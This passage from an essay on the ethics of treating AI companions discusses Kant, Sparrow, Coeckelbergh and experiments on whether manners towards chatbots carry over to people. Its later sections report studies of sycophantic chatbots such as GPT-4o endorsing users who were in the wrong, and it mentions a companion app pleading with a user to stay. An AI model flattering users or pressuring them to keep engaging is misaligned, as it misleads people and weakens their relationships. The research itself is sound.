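Still, giving orders to machines is not wrong in general. Nobody thinks less of a driver for telling the satnav to be quiet. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people should own robots as servants, which is useful as long as it dehumanises nobody. Bryson's "slaves" are not people, and she holds that it would be wrong to let users think they are. Companion apps have trouble meeting that condition. HiWaifu, for example, offers a "Virtual Wife", which invites users to imagine a person whom they own.

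### Designing for servitude

Companies decide how a product responds to orders and insults. Apple's assistant Siri used to answer one sexist insult with "I'd blush if I could", and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, named a 2019 report *I'd Blush if I Could* after the reply. According to the EQUALS Skills Coalition, UNESCO's partner on the report, Apple had by then changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that", but the assistant remained as submissive as before. Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases* gives a conservative estimate that 5% of all interactions with voice assistants were sexually explicit.

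Saniye Gülser Corat, UNESCO's director for gender equality, argued that this "hardwired subservience" affects how people speak to female voices and also provides a model of how women respond to requests. The second effect could reach people who never use the assistant, such as a girl who hears her father swear at Siri and get a coy answer. The report's recommendations, according to UN News' *Are robots sexist?*, include ending female voices as the default and programming assistants to discourage abusive language. A default matters less for companions, because users often choose the persona. But a company could make Maya less submissive by programming it to object to insults or end the conversation.

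Philosophers have also debated whether it would be wrong to build a servant that was itself a person. Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, defends the idea, arguing that such a being could want to serve and need not suffer by it. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Others object to the designers' attitude. They argue that people who build a person so that it will almost certainly choose to serve are too ready to steer someone else's choices, which is manipulative even if the servant is content and no worse off.

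Maya is very probably not a person, so Daniel enslaves nobody. The objection about attitude comes closest to applying to him, because it doesn't depend on harm and some users design bots for their own needs. If Daniel wrote Maya's personality so that it would never disagree, he acted much as those designers would, except that he had nobody's choices to steer. Philosophers who write about cruelty to robots disagree about whether an attitude can be a vice when it has no real target.

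### Kant's dog

The best-known argument against mistreating robots avoids that disagreement because it is a prediction about what people like Daniel will do later. It goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that people have direct duties only to rational beings. In Kant's view, a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work does the dog no wrong. Kant still condemned the shooting, because "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) explores whether robotic companions should have limited legal protection, much as animals have under laws against abuse. In later work, Darling applies Kant's reasoning to robotic companions.

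The philosopher Tobias Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, sets out the reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. If people regularly mistreat robots that look and behave as if they had feelings, they become more likely to mistreat humans.
2. People ought to avoid whatever makes them more likely to mistreat humans.
3. Therefore people ought to avoid mistreating such robots.

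Flattery argues that Kant's reason for condemning the shooting can also apply to robots, even though dogs feel pain and robots do not. On Flattery's reading, Kant was concerned with the effect on the man rather than the dog's pain. A dog in pain behaves somewhat like a human in pain, so a man who hardens himself to dogs may become harder to people. A robot can behave that way too, so mistreating it could have the same effect.

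Paula Sweeney, another philosopher, objects that people who hit robots don't believe they are causing pain, as people who kick dogs do, so the habit may not carry over. Flattery answers that moral reactions often depend little on such beliefs. In Darling's workshops, groups spent about 45 minutes with robot baby dinosaurs and then refused to destroy them, though they did not believe the robots could feel.

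Those refusals show that people can feel for a machine that they know feels nothing, but not that overriding the feeling weakens it, or that any weakening extends to humans. Surgeons learn to cut into flesh without flinching, and this doesn't seem to make them cruel outside work. Flattery knew of no study that established a causal link between mistreating robots and mistreating humans. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, calls the claim that one leads to the other the "cruel habits" argument. He compares it to the dispute over violent video games and pornography, where two camps of researchers have long scorned each other's evidence. Experiments on manners towards machines test the prediction more directly.

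Most of this debate concerns robots with bodies, which can stagger or cower. Miyahara and Shimizu doubt that habits formed with chatbots would carry over to people, because people talk to chatbots quite differently than they talk to each other. That may be true when someone asks for a recipe. But Daniel types his insults to Maya on the phone he would use to text a girlfriend, and she texts back replies that sound hurt. This is closer to insulting a person than kicking a robot dog is to kicking a child.

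If habits carry over, good ones might as well. Sparrow notes that people who expect children to learn kindness from a robot pet make the same kind of assumption as people who fear that cruel habits will carry over. Even those who hope that acting out a violent fantasy on a robot will keep someone from acting it out on a person assume that robots influence conduct.

Flattery draws an awkward conclusion for supporters of the argument, that they have a reason to want fewer robots that seem to feel, since those are the ones people could practise cruelty on. A Maya that answered insults as flatly as the updated Siri might be safer for Daniel than one that sounded hurt.

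### Cruelty as a vice in itself

Darling has also used robots to measure character. In an article from the MIT Alumni Association, she describes a study in which people with little empathic concern for others treated a robot differently from people with a lot. If that is right, a man might be cruel to both Maya and his colleagues without either habit causing the other.

Sparrow's own argument doesn't depend on predicting harm to other people. He gives three imaginary cases. In the first, a man beats a lifelike robot dog, which cowers and cries out, and eventually "kills" it with a baseball bat. In the second, a man speaks gently to his white robot butler but swears at his black one and beats it. In the third, your former partner builds a robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it. Sparrow expects many people to condemn all three, even if nobody else ever suffers as a result.

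Sparrow argues that a vice includes what someone feels and fantasises about as well as what they do. In his view, only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot, so the pleasure is itself cruel, whatever the person does next.

By this standard, Daniel's insults count against him because he enjoys the apologies. Someone who typed the same words to see how the software would respond might not enjoy anyone's pain, real or imagined. His orders are harder to judge. Wanting a partner who can't refuse may show contempt for other people's wishes, but a woman who has just left a violent husband may want one as a rest from someone else's temper. As in the case of the butlers, a comparison would be better evidence. If Daniel thanked a male assistant and barked at Maya, that would suggest something about his attitude to women. UNESCO's worry about female voices could rest partly on such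 differences, without any claim about carry-over.

Sparrow goes further and holds that enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is unethical. This seems too broad, because a reader can enjoy the revenge in a thriller without wishing anyone dead. Daniel's behaviour looks worse because he writes the insults himself and does it to get apologies, but it differs only in degree. Some users who write dark stories with a chatbot would fall between him and the thriller reader.

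The argument also doesn't settle whether Maya damaged Daniel's character. If he was cruel before he downloaded the app, his insults only reveal it. But the app might instead have given him a new taste for humiliating others. If vices consist partly of what people enjoy, that would make his character worse even if he stayed courteous to every human he met. Researchers would struggle to detect such a change, because his friends would have noticed nothing.

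### Why kindness might not count

Sparrow thinks people can show real vices in how they treat robots but, with rare exceptions, no real virtues. He imagines an owner who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for "walks" and speaks to it kindly, and he finds nothing admirable in this. He offers two explanations for the asymmetry.

The first argument concerns failed attempts. We judge attempted murder to be nearly as bad as murder, even when the attempt was hopelessly incompetent. We are less generous to someone whose attempt to help could never have worked, because a person who really wanted to help would have found out what helps. Cruelty and kindness to a robot both fail, because the robot can neither suffer nor benefit, but the failure makes the cruelty only a little less bad and the kindness much less good. Sparrow adds that it is sensible to be suspicious of apparent virtue, because a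 community loses more by overlooking vice than by overlooking virtue.

That would still leave the kind owner some credit. Sparrow removes it by appealing to practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the ability to see what is worth doing in a given situation and how to do it. This ability requires some understanding of what a good human life is and how the world works. Aristotle held that every virtue requires practical wisdom. A practically wise person would know that a robot can't benefit from kindness and would direct the kindness to someone who could, so patting the robot isn't an exercise of the virtue. Vices don't require practical wisdom, so mistreating a robot can still be cruel despite the same mistake about the target.

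Sparrow allows some exceptions. Wincing when a man kicks a robot dog can be a sign of kindness if it comes from concern for real dogs. A person who reasonably mistakes a robot for an animal or a human might also treat it with real kindness. In 2020 Sparrow thought engineers were a long way from building robots that could cause this mistake for more than a moment. The mistake is easier to make in text. A man who comforts a bot on a dating site, with no reason to suspect it isn't human, could be acting kindly by Sparrow's standard. Someone who says good night to a Replika companion usually has no reasonable grounds for thinking it is human.

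### Coeckelbergh's reply

In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, Coeckelbergh (2021) rejects the asymmetry between kindness and cruelty to robots. If people are quicker to condemn than to praise, he argues, perhaps they ought to praise more. He also argues that vice requires knowledge as much as virtue does, because someone who does wrong deliberately has to know what they are doing and to what. If knowing that a robot feels nothing prevents kindness from being real, it should also prevent cruelty from being real.

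This objection exposes a weakness in the comparison with attempted murder. An incompetent murderer believes there is a victim and means to kill them. Daniel knows there is nobody to hurt, so he isn't trying to hurt anyone. His insults are more like stabbing a photograph. Sparrow can still say that it is nasty to enjoy stabbing a photograph, but that criticism depends on the enjoyment, and the comparison with failed attempts adds little to it.

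Coeckelbergh's other main objection is that a person could practise kindness on a robot in order to be kind to people later. Lamentbot, the imaginary chatbot for training therapists, would work this way. The person needn't be under any illusion or showing real kindness during the practice. Choosing a good method of training even takes some practical wisdom. Sparrow accepts that someone might become kind this way, and denies only that the practice is itself kind. So the disagreement matters less for a shy user who rehearses conversations with a companion than for someone who is simply nice to it every evening.

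Coeckelbergh also asks how much a person may get wrong before virtue becomes impossible. Someone may believe that a robot acts by itself when a hidden operator controls it, yet know that it is a machine. If a single false belief ruled out virtue, few people could be kind even to animals. Sparrow could reply that the only beliefs that matter are those about whether the target can benefit. But a user might be polite to Maya for another reason, such as a belief that "kindness leads to more kindness", which could be true even if Maya is only a program.

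Finally, Coeckelbergh asks who decides what is real. Companies sell robots as friends, and people with power have often denied or misjudged the needs of others, including women, non-white people and animals. This history is a reason to be humble about future machines. It gives less support to the claim that being nice to today's chatbots is a virtue, because past mistakes about other minds don't make it likely that a chatbot has one. A user who is polite in case Maya can feel might still be acting wisely, because politeness takes so little effort.

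### When ignoring a chatbot is wiser

Miyahara and Shimizu use the concept of practical wisdom to argue that taking a chatbot's requests at face value can itself reflect badly on a person. They start with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google dismissed the claim. Lemoine had talked with LaMDA for more than six months and thought Google should respect its wishes, including its request that the company consider its "personal well-being".

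Aristotle held that each virtue lies between two failings. A friendly person, for example, is usually pleasant but will confront a friend who makes a bigoted remark. Miyahara and Shimizu think compassion likewise goes too far when someone extends it to anything that produces the right sentences. In their view, a morally mature person has the wisdom to tell genuine social interaction from an artificial imitation, and so would at least pause before responding to a chatbot's plea as they would to an employee's.

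They divide this skill into two abilities. One is to question first impressions. People can often see at once that a smiling friend is delighted, and they seldom question whether the friend has a mind. That habit was mostly harmless when very few mindless things seemed to have minds, but chatbots now give that impression all the time.

The other ability is to consider the whole exchange. LaMDA produced the sentence "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person" after Lemoine told it he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. The writer Janelle Shane made the same point by asking another language model, GPT-3, what it was like being a squirrel. Its output described being a squirrel as very exciting, with plenty of running, jumping and eating.

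An answer to a leading question is poor evidence of a mind, but it doesn't prove that there is no mind, since children also give the answers that adults lead them to. Miyahara and Shimizu rely mainly on broad agreement among experts to conclude that chatbots are mindless.

Their argument is useful to someone whose companion pleads with them to stay. A mother isn't being heartless when she closes an app that has just told her it exists solely for her. She may not have prompted the plea the way Lemoine prompted LaMDA, so she also has to consider the company that designed the app and gains if she stays.

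Miyahara and Shimizu's argument is less useful to Daniel. They mention abusive language as one possible way of mistreating a chatbot, but their argument is about whether to take its words as sincere, and someone can refuse to do that without insulting it. Daniel also doesn't ignore Maya's apologies. He reads them closely and enjoys them because they seem to come from someone he has hurt.

### A test of the asymmetry

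Sparrow regretted not running an experiment to find out how many people share his intuitions. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) ran one with 146 American adults in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*. They wrote 40 short stories about people and robots at ten levels, from very bad conduct to very good. In one, Grace trips up a cleaning robot and laughs. In another, Emma shares her umbrella with a robot that can't get wet. Each participant read four stories from a single level, rated the main character's courage, justice, prudence and temperance on 10-point scales, and then rated how morally permissible the behaviour was.

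If Sparrow's intuitions were common, characters should have lost more credit for cruelty than they gained for kindness. Wang and colleagues found no sign of this and concluded that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty. Their published averages fit that conclusion, since characters scored about 3.1 at the worst level and 7.9 at the best across the four virtues, almost equally far from the scale's midpoint of 5.5.

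The main analysis is weaker than those averages suggest. Wang and colleagues plotted ratings of virtue against ratings of permissibility and found that a cubic curve, which can bend twice, fitted best. They count this shape as symmetrical, but a cubic is symmetrical only about its own central point, which may not be the point where blame turns into praise. The plot could also fail to show an asymmetry that affected both ratings equally. For example, if people found kindness to robots only slightly virtuous and only slightly praiseworthy, the points could still lie on a straight line.

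Participants' answers to the three questions about permissibility were also inconsistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was 0.288, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. Answers to the questions about virtue were highly consistent, but participants seem to have used all of those questions to rate the characters as simply good or bad.

Many of the stories were not only about robots, so participants may have been judging how the characters treated people. In one of the worst, Emma ignores safety warnings in a factory and a robot injures a worker. In one of the best, Ben insists on paying for his shopping when a faulty robot cashier offers him money. A better test would pair stories that differ only in whether the character is kind or cruel to the robot, after first establishing that the kind act would be as good as the cruel act would be bad if done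 to a person.

Sparrow's main claim is about how people should judge, and even a perfect version of the study would measure only how they do judge. He writes that people shouldn't recognise virtue in someone's dealings with robots, and supports this with an argument about practical wisdom that most people could have overlooked. Coeckelbergh makes the same distinction from the other side when he says that people who praise kindness too little should praise it more.

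The result does matter to one part of Sparrow's case. He reports that audiences at his talks seemed to share his intuitions, and he addresses the paper mainly to readers who do. If most people don't share them, fewer readers will start out agreeing with him, and he must rely more on the argument itself.

In one of the stories, Zoe has escaped from a burning building with her robot, whose arm has broken off inside, and she runs back through the flames to fetch the arm. On average, participants rated her above the midpoint for prudence. Sparrow could say that they were wrong, and asking more people would not settle whether he was right.

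## Tests of whether manners towards machines carry over to people

If the cruel-habits argument is right, Daniel's insults to Maya will make him harsher to people. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some people to treat a companion badly and others to treat it well, then observing how both groups treat an uninvolved person. Nobody seems to have done this over weeks or months, but researchers have run much shorter tests of carry-over with voice assistants, robots, bots that play economic games, and language models.

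### Before language-model companions

Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, taught a made-up word to 22 children aged five to ten. An animated agent on a tablet, controlled by a hidden researcher, told each child that saying "bungo" would remind it to talk faster. It then began to speak very slowly, and every child learned to use the word. Afterwards a second agent, the child's parent and a researcher each slowed their speech without mentioning "bungo". Seventeen of the 22 children said it to the second agent, and 13 of 19 said it to their parent. Only four of 22 said it to the researcher, and most of the others waited patiently for her to finish. When parents spoke slowly again at home, 11 of 20 children used the word.

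The children spoke differently to their parents than to the agents. They said "bungo" to the agents matter-of-factly, but 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent did so playfully, and some families came to treat it as a private joke. One girl, whose mother wouldn't speed up, looked into the camera and asked, "Can someone help her?"

So the habit spread easily, but children used it differently depending on whom they were talking to. If adults do the same with curtness, Daniel might become curter with his girlfriend but not with his boss. That is a lot to infer from one harmless word, though, and the study had no comparison group who learned "bungo" from a person. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with a chatbot built on a language model.

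The best-known result for adults is more reassuring. In *Thank You, Siri*, Burton and Gaskin (2019) surveyed and observed 274 people to measure how polite they were in general and to digital assistants. They expected the two to be connected. *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019), a release from their university, BYU, reports that they found no sign that ordering assistants about made adults ruder to people. The researchers had studied young adults, whose habits had mostly formed, and thought children might give a different result. Comparing people with one another also can't easily show whether any of them has changed. Few people talked to Siri about their lives in 2019, so the finding may not apply to AI companions.

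A robot can also influence people by example. Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, put 153 people into groups of three, each with a humanoid robot as a fourth player. The groups played 30 rounds of a railway-building game in which one player's mistake made everyone fail. After each round, some robots made a vulnerable remark, such as a personal disclosure or a joke to ease the tension. Others commented on the task or stayed silent. People with a vulnerable robot talked for 254 seconds on average, about twice as long as people in the other groups, and most of the extra talk was between the humans.

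The robot was there throughout, and the researchers varied its manners rather than the players', so this isn't carry-over in the strict sense. But it suggests that a companion could set a good example. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) supports the more general point that AI can alter how teammates deal with each other. It reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to AI affected their shared language, what they paid attention to and how cohesive they were.

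### Experiments with chatbots and bots

Users seem to become less polite to chatbots as a conversation goes on, according to an experiment with 1,684 people cited in *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), a paper on how politeness affects chatbots' answers. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, propose that such habits then spread to users' dealings with people, an effect they call "norm leakage". They point out that other habits carry over between settings. People who recycle at work, for example, are more likely to do so at home. Habits carry over more readily between similar settings, such as typing to a chatbot and texting a person.

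The clearest evidence that Gu and colleagues cite comes from experiments by Tey and colleagues with 1,261 people. All participants talked to GPT-4, but the researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex. Those who thought they were talking to an AI wrote in a more demanding way, and afterwards they judged an unrelated person's work slightly more harshly (d = 0.24).

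Perhaps talking to Alex made people kinder and talking to an AI had no effect. This possibility hardly matters for someone who takes a problem to ChatGPT instead of a colleague, because they lose whatever good the colleague would have done either way. It matters more for someone who uses an AI companion in addition to a full social life.

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, came closer to Daniel's case by varying how people treated the chatbot. They asked American supervisors to use ChatGPT to write a public statement for a company whose toy had caused health complaints. Some had to tell ChatGPT that it should feel ashamed of its answers and others that it should feel proud, while the rest expressed anger or kept a neutral tone. All then replied to an email from Jamie, an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten an important product test. Two raters, who didn't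 know which group each writer belonged to, scored the 151 replies for hostility from 1 to 5. Supervisors who had told ChatGPT to feel ashamed averaged 2.1, and those who had told it to feel proud averaged 1.2.

That gap is large, but the groups averaged fewer than 40 replies each, and Bernays and colleagues report no significant difference between blame and a neutral tone. Praising ChatGPT may have made people gentler with Jamie, which would still be carry-over, but of good manners. The two tasks were also similar, since both involved responding to poor work. Any carry-over could be a phrase or a bad mood that lasts a few minutes and doesn't become a habit.

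Cooperation may carry over too. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) ran two experiments with 4,171 people. Participants decided whether to cooperate with a partner they were told was a bot or a human, and later with a new human partner. Those who first played with a bot cooperated less with it, and then less with the new partner, than those who first played with a human. Uncooperative bots made people less cooperative later, while bots that played tit-for-tat, copying their partner's last move, made them more cooperative. Tit-for-tat meets selfishness with selfishness, which is the kind of contingent feedback Compton and Nagendran want from companions. A submissive companion is more like a bot that cooperates whatever its partner does.

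Good habits might carry over too, and people can at least begin to learn them from a chatbot. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) built something close to Lamentbot, the imaginary chatbot for training therapists. Each of 968 Americans had three four-minute conversations with a language model playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job. Between conversations, some participants got personal feedback from an AI coach. Compared with people who got no feedback, they did more to encourage the other party to talk (β = 0.59) and gave less unwanted advice (β = −0.57). Another language model scored the conversations, but human raters in a follow-up also tended to find the higher-scoring ones more empathic.

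Only 2.9% of the people who practised without feedback improved reliably, against 21.6% of those with the coach. This fits the claim in *Rituals and Machines* that learners need feedback as well as opportunities to practise, and it suggests that a companion which welcomes any reply would teach its user little. Participants generally reported feeling empathy that they then failed to express, so the coach mainly taught them to express it. They showed this skill only to language models. Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether it carried over to people, for example by making anyone better at comforting a friend the following week.

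### How much mind the user sees

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) suggests why some habits might carry over to people while others don't. If people think an AI has something like human experience, they apply the same "mind schemas" to it that they apply to each other, meaning the expectations they use to work out what someone thinks and feels. What they practise with the AI should then be more likely to show up with people. A man who thinks his words hurt Replika is practising being hurtful, but when he swears at a printer he isn't thinking about its feelings, so he may not be practising anything he would do to his wife.

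Burton and Gaskin similarly thought that their result arose because adults did not personify assistants enough for it to affect their manners. They predicted that a robot with expressive eyes would have a stronger effect. In Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial, people who anthropomorphised the companion more also reported larger social effects. This is only a correlation, and people who take a chatbot seriously may also be more willing to believe that it has affected them.

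Seeing a mind in a machine probably also makes most people treat it better. Tey and colleagues found that participants were more demanding when they thought they were talking to an AI, and the effect still carried over. Carry-over may therefore not require much belief in a mind, although GPT-4's fluent replies could have activated people's mind schemas regardless of what they believed. If Guingrich and Graziano are right, the most worrying case is someone like Daniel, whose enjoyment depends on Maya seeming hurt.

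Researchers could test this by having some people insult a chatbot that sounds hurt and others insult one that answers flatly, then comparing how the two groups treat a stranger. The result would also bear on Flattery's point about wanting fewer robots that seem to feel.

### Lowering people to the level of machines

A humanlike machine might make someone care less about people even if they treat it kindly. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, start from the finding that people judge a category partly by whichever example is on their mind. After thinking about a politician in a scandal, for instance, they trust politicians in general less. Kim and McGill argue that people start to count a machine with apparent feelings as an example of a human, and that because they still see less mind in it than in a person, they come to see less mind in humans in general.

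The five main experiments each had between 195 and 651 participants. In the first, participants watched a video of the same robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who watched it dance attributed more of a mind to it, and were then more willing to support practices such as giving factory workers shakes instead of meals or housing them in tiny capsule rooms (d = 0.38). In another experiment, participants read about a new AI service. Those who read about a virtual therapist that responded to subtle emotions then rated humans as less human than those who read about survey software did, for example as more superficial or mechanical. Reading about an AI that diagnosed illness had no such effect, which suggests that apparent feeling matters more than apparent intelligence.

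Two experiments involved real choices. In one, participants read about an AI customer-service assistant and could then donate a 25-cent bonus to a mental-health fund for human staff. Among those who read that the assistant could adapt to callers' emotional needs, 37% donated, compared with 50% of those who read that it could summarise a caller's details. In the other, participants read an article about AI and then one about harsh working conditions at Amazon, before choosing which gift card they would like to win. Among those who had read that AI could understand emotions, 65% chose Amazon's card, compared with 52% of those who had read that it couldn't do so properly.

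The gift-card result has another possible explanation. The second group's article said that AI lacks "intrinsic human empathy and intuition", which may have raised their opinion of people. The virtual-therapist experiment is less open to this objection because its comparison group read only about survey software, but its effect was small (d = 0.21).

In these experiments, participants watched a clip or read a description and answered questions soon afterwards, without talking to an AI companion. Months of using Replika might strengthen the effect, or might teach users how Replika differs from a friend. Such differences seem to matter, because when Kim and McGill told participants that the robot also had X-ray and thermal vision, those who watched it dance rated people as more human than those who watched it do parkour. Kim and McGill suggest that companies could stress how their machines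 differ from people, for example by telling callers when they are about to speak to a person.

The explanations given by Guingrich and Graziano and by Kim and McGill both offer some reason to make companions less humanlike, but they have different implications for kind users. If habits carry over, as Guingrich and Graziano propose, a woman who is gentle with a very humanlike companion should become gentler with people. If Kim and McGill are right, she might also come to think less of people. The two effects could occur together, so researchers would need to measure both how she treats people and what she thinks of them to distinguish the effects.

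### The dispute over violent video games

Psychologists have argued for decades about a similar question, whether violent video games make players more aggressive. In 2001, Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman pooled the available studies and concluded that they do. Critics replied that the effects were small and that journals favoured positive results. They also objected to artificial measures of aggression, such as how loud a blast of noise a player chose to give an opponent. In 2015, Christopher Ferguson compared violence in films and games with rates of real violence over many years and found no consistent link.

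Some of the chatbot experiments share these weaknesses. Writing a stern email to an imaginary subordinate is very different from treating a wife with contempt, and the effect may be gone by the next morning. But researchers have learned from disputes like the one over games. Tey and colleagues, Harrell and Traeger, and Kim and McGill all registered their studies in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that support a hypothesis.

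Carry-over is perhaps more plausible for chatbots than for games. Someone who shoots soldiers in a game practises little that they could repeat at work, whereas someone who sends ChatGPT a curt message could send a colleague the same words. But carry-over from chatbots may be harder to confirm outside the laboratory. Ferguson could consult crime figures, but governments don't collect figures on rude emails. Gu and colleagues also point out that messaging apps already encouraged people to be brief and direct, so a general decline in courtesy wouldn't show that chatbots had caused it.

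Experiments so far have found that habits formed with language models carry over to people only for a short time after a conversation, and the effects are mostly small. Some researchers already write as if the matter were settled. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), for example, state in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that these habits "do not stay on-screen". A firm answer about chatbots will probably take years, since the argument about video games continued even after Anderson and Bushman pooled dozens of studies in 2001.

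## Experiments with flattering and unflattering chatbots

Some experiments vary how a chatbot treats people, randomly assigning some to a chatbot that takes their side and others to one that doesn't. Most of the carry-over experiments instead varied how people treated a machine or what they believed it was. Cheng and colleagues studied single conversations about quarrels, while Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Both teams recruited American adults and used versions of GPT-4o, so their participants were more like people who ask ChatGPT for advice than people with long-standing Replika partners.

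### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured how much existing chatbots flatter. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about questionable acts, such as lying about having sent documents. In one Reddit post, a group had left their rubbish hanging from a tree because the park had no bins. The top commenter explained that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the group's intention to clean up "commendable".

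The best-known result is that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This figure is easy to misread because it seems to be an average of gaps in percentage points. On the requests for advice, for example, human advisers endorsed what the user had done or planned in 39% of the replies that took a clear side, while the models did so in about 87%, more than twice as often. Cheng and colleagues report this as a 48% gap, meaning percentage points.

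The calculation excludes replies that took no clear side, which were the majority. For a typical model, it included only 885 of the 3,027 replies. An earlier version of the article by Cheng and colleagues also calculated explicit endorsements as a share of all replies, and nine of the 11 models still endorsed users more often than people did. Endorsement rates for the questionable acts ranged from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for a DeepSeek model.

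The team ran these tests in 2025, and companies have since replaced many of the models. However, when Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies for *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, they found no trend towards more flattery over time.

### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. In one post, a man spends Christmas at his brother's house three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. He tells his parents and siblings that his own wife is pregnant. His sister-in-law finds out and cries for the rest of the holiday.

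Reddit readers had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o's answers had supported the poster. The researchers used those answers as the flattering replies. For the unflattering replies, they had GPT-4o rewrite its answers to follow the arguments of the top human comment. The man in the Christmas story would read either that he had handled things "as cautiously as possible" or that he had shown "a lack of consideration".

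In the third experiment, 800 people each talked to a chatbot, over eight messages, about a real quarrel of their own. The researchers had turned away about half of the people they recruited because those people could not recall a quarrel very similar to any of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. They told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Their instructions to the two chatbots were otherwise nearly identical. Both had to be polite and empathic, and neither could suggest an apology unless the user asked about one.

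Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends. The table shows how much higher or lower the flattered participants scored than the criticised ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying its stated source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
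| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Cheng and colleagues label these figures β, but they are points on the scale rather than standard deviations. For the live chat, the published margins of error imply differences of about 0.6 standard deviations in feeling right and 0.25 in willingness to make amends. Effects may have been smaller in the live chat because people know far more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, and so have more to weigh against a chatbot's opinion.

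Each chatbot in the live experiment gave its verdict regardless of the merits of the quarrel, so the critical one would tell even people who had done nothing wrong that they were at fault. The researchers had also chosen quarrels in which either side might have a reasonable case. Some of the people who didn't want to apologise after being flattered may therefore have owed no apology. Fault was clearer in the imagined quarrels, because Reddit readers had agreed that the author was in the wrong.

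What the chatbots talked about may explain part of the difference. The flattering one raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, and the critical one did so much more often. Users who hear only about their own reasons may see less need to apologise. However, this analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not separately vary how often a chatbot mentioned the other person and whether it approved of the user.

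In the imagined quarrels, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but these messages had no real recipient. They also partly repeat the ratings, because the instructions asked participants to explain why they were "in the right or in the wrong".

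### Neutral tone, AI labels and warnings

The first experiment tested whether flattery has less effect in a plainer style. Half the participants read replies written like a close friend's, with openings such as "Hey there, you're definitely not in the wrong", and the rest read the same content in a neutral, machine-like style. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

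In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The flattering reply influenced both groups about equally, even though participants trusted the supposed person more and thought that person's advice was better. It had more influence on participants who thought the adviser was objective, which is a problem because people tend to think of computers as objective.

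In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to the flattering chatbot from the live experiment about a real quarrel. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The mildest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A stronger one warned that the chatbot may "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the strongest added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

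The two stronger banners slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot (d between −0.11 and −0.18) and made them less inclined to use it again. None of the banners reliably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and the largest difference was d = −0.09. A small benefit is still possible, because the margin of error for willingness to make amends under the plain warning about flattery reached d = 0.17. Everyone in this experiment talked to a flattering chatbot, so the results can't show how much the flattery influenced them.

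Participants who saw the warnings also felt just as understood and cared for, which may be why the warnings failed. Lawmakers in California and New York have considered or adopted rules on companion chatbots that include similar disclosures. The results suggest that labels could reduce how much people rely on a flattering chatbot without making its advice about a quarrel less persuasive.

### Three weeks of flattery

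In five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in total, Ibrahim and colleagues examined the kind of support that flattery provides. In the first, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on, then rated how much different kinds of support would matter to them if they came from an AI (half the participants) or from someone close to them (the other half). Those considering a person placed much more value on understanding and care (d = 0.77) and on recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64). Practical information mattered equally to both groups.

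In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot. The flattering one scored higher on understanding and care (d = 0.54) and on recognising their strengths (d = 0.73), both of which people had said they wanted from friends and family. It scored no higher on information (d = 0.07).

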